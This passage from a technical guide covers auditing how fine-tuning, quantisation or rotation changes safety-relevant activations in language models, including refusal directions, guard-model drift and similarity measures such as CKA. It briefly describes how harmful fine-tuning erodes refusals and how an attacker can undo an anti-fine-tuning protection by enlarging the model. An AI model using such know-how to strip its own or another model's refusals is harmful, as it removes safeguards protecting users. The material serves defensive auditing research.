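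The Fisher score fails on the model offered as evidence against drift. It rose from 0.97 to 1.01 while WildGuard lost most of its refusals. The class distance, which is not scale-free, fell by 28%. Together, these changes imply that the spread within the classes fell by about 31%, so the activations shrank almost evenly, and the Fisher score is unaffected by isotropic scaling. Whether the shrinkage matters after RMSNorm depends on the part of the activation that all prompts share. The next layer received classes that were closer together if the shared part kept its length, but about the same separation as before if that part shrank in proportion.

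Granite Guardian's zeros are suspicious because, with only 64 prompts, even unrelated activations should have a CKA clearly above zero. The fine-tuned model also had a cosine similarity of exactly 0 with the original, and all its answers were unclassifiable. All of this would fit if the software recorded every activation of the fine-tuned model as zero, perhaps after a numerical overflow. The drift of 48.64 would then be the length of the original activations within the safety subspace. This is a guess, but fewer than 200 gentle training steps on harmless instructions are unlikely to erase every difference between prompts. Most of the evidence for CKA depends on this row.

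The regularised Granite Guardian is also weaker evidence than it looks. Its training penalised changes in activations on the same prompts the team later used to measure CKA, so it was partly trained to score highly.

The refusal rates are also unreliable. Hossain and colleagues scored answers to 20 harmful prompts by keyword, so WildGuard's drop from 35% to 5% is a change from seven refusals to one, and LlamaGuard went from one to three. A guard model's job is to label requests, which it can do correctly without the usual words of refusal. The original LlamaGuard's answers matched neither category on 90% of the prompts, which suggests that the keywords didn't suit it. In a larger test of WildGuard, with LlamaGuard as the judge, the share of successful attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning and fell to 3.6% with the penalty. The damage to WildGuard is therefore probably real, but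 smaller than the drop in refusals suggests.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model can also keep a clear representation of harm but refuse fewer harmful requests. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 worked solutions in maths, code and general reasoning. The 3B model then fulfilled 20.3% of harmful requests, up from 10.0%, and the 7B model fulfilled 25.3%, up from 13.3%. The same training didn't make a 14B model less safe, and models from two other families didn't fulfil more harmful requests after similar training.

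For each model version and layer, Zhu and colleagues trained one probe to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts and another to predict whether the model would refuse a harmful prompt. The harmfulness probe had an accuracy of about 0.98 both before and after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the refusal probe did no better at any layer than always guessing the more common outcome. They conclude that the models still recognise harm but no longer act on it.

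The first result is solid but limited, because the team trained new probes on each version. A new probe would also detect harm perfectly in the toy model whose harmfulness coordinate shrank to a tenth of its original size, even though that model complies with harmful requests. A probe trained on the parent and applied unchanged to the successor would show whether harm still has the same direction and scale.

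The second probe's collapse is less dramatic than it sounds. The original 3B model refused 274 of the 300 harmful prompts, so always guessing "refusal" was right about 91% of the time. At the first layer where the probe beat guessing, its accuracy was 0.923, compared with 0.917 for guessing. The fine-tuned models still declined to fulfil 75 to 80% of harmful requests.

The decision may have moved to a later point in the answer. Both probes used the activation at the end of the prompt. After fine-tuning, the 3B model reasoned at length before 46% of its answers, and 41.7% of those answers were harmful, compared with 1.9% of the rest. If the decision happens during the reasoning, no probe on the prompt can predict the outcome well. The 14B model fits this explanation, since it almost never reasoned at length and its refusal probe became slightly more accurate. Testing probes at several points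 in the reasoning would help check this explanation.

The team also compared how much each layer changed on harmful and on harmless prompts, using the ratio

(1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts)

In the 3B model, the ratio of the distance on harmful prompts to the distance on harmless prompts reached 2.27 at layer 23, where the two distances were 0.181 and 0.080. Using only the distance on harmful prompts, the auditor would have picked the last layer, where it was largest, at 0.541. But the distance on harmless prompts was almost as large there, giving a ratio of 1.02. The ratio does not reflect the amount of change, however. At layer 6 it was 2.21, although both distances were below 0.03.

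A high ratio can also arise without any change specific to safety. If the harmful prompts resemble each other more than the harmless ones do, the same amount of random change lowers CKA more for the harmful prompts. An auditor could check for this using harmless prompts on a single subject, such as cooking.

Averaging over layers can hide the change too. Zhu and colleagues measured how far activations on harmful prompts moved along a direction that separates refusing from complying. Over layers 20 to 26 of the 3B model, the average shift was close to zero (−0.013) because some layers moved towards refusal and others away from it, but the average absolute shift was 0.47. In the 7B model, all the chosen layers moved away from refusal, and the average shift was −7.08. The rate of harmful answers had roughly doubled in both models, but an auditor who averaged signed shifts would have found the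 problem only in the 7B model.

The choice of layers also matters. A training penalty on those seven layers of the 3B model reduced their shift to nearly zero, but the model still fulfilled 18.7% of harmful requests because later layers had shifted. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 brought the rate back to 10.0%.

### Tracking length and direction separately

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, avoid relying on a single measure of drift. They extract several refusal directions from the original model and collect them as the perpendicular, unit-length columns of a matrix B₀. For an activation h on a harmful prompt, they track

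projected norm = ‖B₀ᵀh‖

alignment = ‖B₀ᵀh‖ / ‖h‖

The paper defines alignment as the cosine between h and its projection onto the refusal directions, which simplifies to this ratio. Suppose h = (3, 4) and the second coordinate is the refusal direction. The projected norm is 4 and the alignment is 0.8. Halving the whole activation halves the projected norm to 2 but leaves the alignment at 0.8, and a following RMSNorm would undo the change. Raising only the first coordinate to 9.17 leaves the projected norm at 4 but halves the alignment to 0.4, and RMSNorm would then pass on a refusal component half as strong as before. Alignment is therefore more relevant than the projected norm for the residual stream of an RMSNorm model.

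A third measure extracts the refusal directions again from the fine-tuned model, as B_t, and compares the two sets:

subspace drift = 1 − ‖B₀ᵀB_t‖* / k

where k is the number of directions. If a fine-tune keeps three of four directions and replaces the last with a perpendicular one, the drift is 0.25. Choosing different axes within the same subspace doesn't affect it, but rotating the residual stream does.

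Asif and Mohammadi Amiri fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on only ten harmful examples. Projected norm and alignment fell steadily while subspace drift and the rate of successful attacks rose. On one benchmark, 70.5% of attacks succeeded with ordinary LoRA and 0.85% with their method, which penalises changes within the refusal subspace. With their method, accuracy on school maths problems was 67% instead of 76%. Because all three measures worsened together, the experiment can't show which one to trust when they disagree.

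The projected norm, the alignment and the subspace drift also ignore sign. After the toy update that reversed harmfulness and made the model comply, the harmful request's projected norm is still 1 and its alignment is still 0.71. The subspace drift is 0 because the new refusal direction spans the same line as the old one. The individual signed coordinates B₀ᵀh would show the reversal, and the auditor has already computed them.

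## Testing whether a finding survives another choice

Each tool ignores different changes, so an auditor should check a report of a difference, or of no difference, between two models before acting on it. The procedure below has seven steps, most of which only involve rerunning the tool that produced the finding.

| Step | What the auditor does | What counts against the finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the claim | states what changed and which transformations should leave the claim true | the claim is too vague to name any |
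| 2. Transform | applies an exact function-preserving transformation to one model and reruns the tool | a result meant to describe behaviour changes |
| 3. Reseed | reruns the tool with new random seeds and no transformation | the result varies as much as the reported difference |
| 4. Align | fits freer and freer maps between the two models' activations | a difference disappears under a rotation, or a match needs an arbitrary linear map |
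| 5. Compare | runs the tool on a similar but harmless update | the harmless update gives the same result |
| 6. Plant | makes a known harmful change in a copy of the model | the tool misses it |
| 7. Confirm | tests behaviour or intervenes on the activations | the models don't behave as claimed |

The claim that the successor represents harm differently is too vague to test. The claim that it will refuse fewer harmful requests is about outputs, so it should hold under any transformation that preserves the model's function. The claim that the old probe will stop working is about the coordinates the probe reads, and a rotation can make it true without changing any output. A measurement can support one of these last two claims without supporting the other.

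### A rotation that changed a quarter of the decisions

After multiplying an RMSNorm model's gains into the next weights, the auditor can rotate the model exactly with the edits from *SliceGPT*. For a rotation Q, with activations written as rows, the embedding matrix and each block's output matrix become WQ, while each block's input matrix and the final readout become QᵀW. The auditor also rotates any output biases, and should then check that the original and rotated models give the same answers.

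Karasan did this with a tool that checks whether a retrieved document contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The tool selects how many principal components of the document's token activations to keep, then measures how much of the answer's activations lies in the space those components span. It classifies the document by comparing this score with a fixed threshold.

The tool chooses the number of components using column-permutation parallel analysis, which compares the variance along each component with the variance expected by chance. It estimates the chance level by shuffling each coordinate's values separately across tokens, which breaks the correlations between coordinates. It then keeps components in decreasing order of variance until one fails to exceed the 95th percentile of the shuffled results.

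This reference depends on the coordinates. Shuffling preserves the diagonal of the covariance matrix and, on average, makes the other entries zero. A rotation changes that diagonal but not the variances along the principal components. Suppose 192 activations vary only along the first of two coordinates, with a variance of 4. Shuffling doesn't change this variance, so the threshold from the shuffled data is also 4 and the method keeps no components. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate has a variance of 2. The largest component still has a variance of 4, but the threshold drops to about 2.3, so the method keeps one component.

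Karasan proves that a better shuffle can't avoid the problem. No reference built only from the activations can keep the exact distribution of values in every coordinate, treat all rotated coordinate systems alike, and also remove correlations. Every direction is a coordinate axis in some rotated system, so the first two requirements fix the distribution along every direction. That determines the full set of activation vectors, so the procedure can only reorder them, which leaves their correlations unchanged.

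One solution is to stop preserving the exact distributions, for example by drawing the reference from a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. When comparing two models, the auditor can instead shuffle whole inputs, as Gröger and colleagues do, because this shuffle doesn't depend on either model's coordinates.

The experiment covered five models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and three question-answering datasets, with five transformations per model. In the median comparison, the transformation changed 79% of the component counts and 26% of the decisions. To measure noise, Karasan reran the analysis on the untransformed RMSNorm models with a new random seed. This changed 74 of 1,200 component counts and none of the 1,200 decisions, so randomness can't explain the effect.

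The cause of the changed decisions is less certain. The full tool also standardises each coordinate, which makes the diagonal entries equal but is itself sensitive to rotation. Karasan therefore ran a version that only centres the data. The variances along the principal components stayed the same apart from rounding, yet 1,141 of 1,200 component counts changed. So the shuffled reference can change the count by itself, but the 26% comes from the full tool, where standardising may be partly responsible. The tool was also fairly weak, with a median AUROC of 0.70, so many documents probably scored close to the threshold. Two rotation-invariant scores did about as well, and the transformations changed them by less than one ten-millionth.

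The study concerns one method of counting dimensions, applied to retrieval in small models, and is not a safety audit. Its error rates don't apply to a refusal probe or a crosscoder, but the same design can be used to test them.

### When passing the transformation test means little

The rotation test is informative only if the tool could have failed it. CKA always passes because it is defined to be unaffected by rotation, and a tool that printed the same number for every pair of models would pass too.

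Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) had this problem with α in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*. Some researchers use α, the exponent of a power law fitted to the squared singular values of a layer's weight matrix, to judge the layer's quality from its weights alone. Values from 2 to 6 supposedly indicate good training. Multiplying one ReLU layer by a constant and dividing the next by it can give measures such as the matrix norm any value, but it doesn't change α. Rotating the matrix doesn't change α either, because the singular values stay the same.

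The team therefore used a looser test on 100 small networks that recognised handwritten digits with an average accuracy of 96.8%. Every layer's average α was in the good range. When they reset one middle layer to its weights from before training, many networks stayed accurate although the layer's α moved far outside the range. Randomising a layer ruined the accuracy of some networks while the layer's α stayed around 5.

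This is good evidence against using α to judge a model, but it isn't an exact transformation test, because the reset layer no longer computes quite the same thing. Also, a claim that a layer has been trained should change when someone undoes the training.

### Fitting freer and freer maps

Trying several alignments shows what kind of change separates two models. The auditor first compares the raw activations, then fits a rotation, a rotation with one scale factor, and finally an unrestricted linear map. The score at each stage is the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of squared error to the target's variance. To compare individual neurons, the auditor can try reordering them before fitting a rotation. But *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) shows that reordering alone understates the agreement when two models mix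 the same features into their neurons differently.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that allowing more maps can never lower the best possible score. For example, the best linear map scores at least as well as the best rotation, because every rotation is a linear map. This ordering held in all 12,459 pairs of layers they compared across 58 image models. A better fit with a freer map is therefore not evidence of similarity by itself, and the auditor should look at how much the score rises each time more maps are allowed. On inputs not used for fitting, a freer map that has fitted noise may even score worse than a rotation.

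*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) fitted maps from image models to brain-scan data and tested them on 515 other images. The best near-rotation ranked the correct image first 29% of the time, compared with 51% for the best ridge regression. Much of the mismatch was therefore linear but not a rotation, and a good deal of it remained even with the less constrained ridge regression.

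Almudévar and Ortega also recommend fitting maps in both directions. If the successor has lost information, a map from the old model to the successor can be perfect while the reverse map fails. But the reverse map can still score well if the lost information accounted for little of the variance. In the earlier four-prompt example, the successor lost the harmfulness coordinate, yet the map back to the old model still explains 400/404, or 99%, of the variance. The auditor should therefore also measure the gap between harmful and harmless prompts after each alignment.

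A score can test an alignment only if the alignment can change it. A rotation can't change CKA, so an unchanged CKA doesn't show whether the rotation was a good fit. In a simulation with a known answer, however, *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) found that free maps could raise the measured agreement above the true shared structure.

A test can also vary how closely two models' distances must match. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* counts the neighbour pairs that two models share, weighting each by exp(−|ln(D/D′)|/τ), where D and D′ are the pair's rescaled distances in the two models. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1 but only 0.00007 at τ = 0.01. Larger models agreed more on which inputs were neighbours, but this trend flattened as τ shrank. Whether the models are converging therefore depends on how closely their distances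 must match.

### Harmless updates and planted changes

A harmless update used for comparison should have the same starting model, training method, number of steps and amount of data as the real one. Several harmless updates are better than one. If there were no real difference between the real update and the harmless ones, the chance of the real update changing the score more than all the others would be one in 20 with 19 harmless updates, and one in five with only four.

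Planting a known change tests for the opposite error, which is missing a real change. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a paper on auditing models' answers, tests methods both with and without planted changes. Its benchmark rebuilds data from real answers and shifts chosen groups by known amounts. Every flag is a false positive when nothing is planted, and planting effects lets the benchmark also measure how many of them a method finds and how many of its flags are correct.

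An auditor comparing two models can plant the toy update that shrank harmfulness in two copies, one with compensating weights and one without, and check that only the copy without them refuses less. If a tool gives the same verdict on both copies, that verdict alone can't support a claim about refusal. Planting changes of several sizes also shows how small a change the tool can detect.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* why a high score can't replace this control. They started with random numbers and adjusted them to score as high as possible against recordings from monkeys' brains. In one dataset, CKA came close to its maximum of 1 even though a decoder read the animal's task less accurately from the adjusted numbers than from the real recordings. Some versions of linear regression had the same problem, even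 when scored on held-out data. Within a single dataset, the score needed to recover most of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 depending on the measure, so no general threshold for "similar enough" would have worked.

### Confirming the claim on new prompts

The final test should use prompts that were not used to find the difference. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) recommends this for written descriptions of how two models differ, because the true differences are rarely known. It also warns against combining how often a description applies with how reliably it identifies the right model. Suppose one behaviour appears in 4% of the successor's answers and none of the old model's, while another appears in 52% of the successor's and 48% of the old model's. Both rates differ by 4 percentage points, but the first behaviour could be a backdoor,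 while the second barely distinguishes the models.

To support a causal claim, the auditor also needs to intervene, for example by restoring a direction's old strength and checking whether refusals return.

### Two invented updates

The numbers in this example are invented. A chat model has a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates, and its average activations on harmful and harmless inputs are 2.0 apart along its harmfulness direction. One auditor reports that a 4-bit copy has lost the distinction, because the gap along the original model's direction is only 0.03. Another reports that fine-tuning changed nothing, because the gap is 1.92 once a linear map has been fitted from the fine-tuned model's activations back to the original model's.

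| Step | 4-bit copy, reported as having lost the distinction | Fine-tune, reported as unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Write the claim | it will refuse less; this should survive rotation | it will refuse as often; this should survive rotation, but not the shrinking of one direction alone |
| Transform the parent | gap falls from 2.0 to −0.02 | gap stays at 2.0 |
| Reseed with new prompt samples | gap varies by 0.1 | gap varies by 0.1 |
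| Align with no map | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Align with a rotation | 1.94 | 0.20 |
| Align with a rotation and scale | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| Align with any linear map | 1.95 | 1.92 |
| Compare with a harmless update | 1.95 after plain 4-bit rounding, no map | 1.93 after a harmless fine-tune, no map |
| Plant a tenfold shrinkage | 0.19 after a rotation, so detected | 1.95 after a linear map, so missed |
| Confirm on 500 harmful requests | refuses 481; the parent refuses 485 | refuses 205; refuses 470 with the direction restored |

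For the 4-bit copy, rotating the parent sets off the same alarm even though the rotation doesn't change the parent's outputs. Once the auditor fits a rotation, the drop shrinks to 0.06, which is about what plain rounding causes. The planted shrinkage shows that fitting a rotation would not have hidden a real loss. Four fewer refusals out of 500 is well within sampling noise. The auditor should therefore withdraw the finding.

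The report on the fine-tune passes the transformation and reseeding tests because a linear map absorbs any rotation. But the match appears only when the tool allows an arbitrary linear map, and the tool misses the planted loss. The fine-tune shrank the harmfulness direction to a tenth of its original size without adjusting the next weights to compensate. Restoring the direction to its original size brings back most of the refusals, which is good evidence that the shrinkage caused the failure.

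### Claims about mechanisms and future training

For some claims, it is wrong to require that a result survive every change that preserves the outputs, because two networks can produce the same output by different mechanisms. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes small networks that draw a symmetrical skull. One represents the symmetry internally, while conventionally trained networks usually represent the two halves separately. Perturbing the weights reveals the difference. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent in their outputs and still respond differently to intervention.

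The rotation test is still useful for mechanisms despite this objection, because rotating a model keeps its mechanism and changes only the coordinates. If adding a vector v to the activations makes the original model refuse, adding the rotated vector vQ makes the rotated copy refuse too. A claim about a feature's effect should therefore hold after rotation, provided the intervention is rotated with the model. It need not hold for a different network that gives the same outputs.

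Claims about future training need more care, because Adam does depend on the coordinates. When Zhang and colleagues randomly rotated the whole parameter space, training with Adam slowed by 16% for a small GPT-2 and by 96% for a vision transformer. Mixing only the weights that lead into the same neuron didn't slow training, and a rotation based on the gradients' singular vectors made it faster. A residual-stream rotation mixes weights within each neuron in the matrices that read from the stream, but not in those that write to it, so the 16% figure doesn't directly apply. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) adds that the coordinates can influence which solution Adam finds.

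A developer can use a function-preserving change as a safety measure. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) multiply a few singular values of selected weight matrices by a large factor and insert extra layers that cancel the effect. The outputs stay the same, but the loss becomes so steeply curved that fine-tuning needs much smaller steps, which slows down anyone trying to train the model for harmful purposes. A tool that ignores all function-preserving changes would miss this protection. However, the team also proves that an attacker who knows enough about the protection can restore fast training by making the model larger.

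To test a claim about future training, the auditor should keep the weights exactly as the developer will release them, because transforming one version first would change what is being tested. The auditor should then run the same short fine-tune on both versions and compare how many steps each needs to reach the same behaviour.

### What to put in the report

The auditor should report the claim, the layer, the prompts, any centring or rescaling, the changes that the tool ignores, and any steps they skipped. They should also give the score at every stage of alignment, even if only one score supports the conclusion, and list which inputs they used for fitting and which for scoring. The main result should appear beside the seed noise, the results for harmless updates, and the smallest planted change that the tool detected.

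The finding for the invented fine-tune could read: "At this layer, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts fell from 2.0 to 0.20. A rotation and a common scale did not restore it, but an arbitrary linear map did. A matched harmless fine-tune left the gap at 1.93. Refusals fell from 485 to 205 out of 500, and restoring the direction raised them to 470. We did not test whether further training would behave differently."
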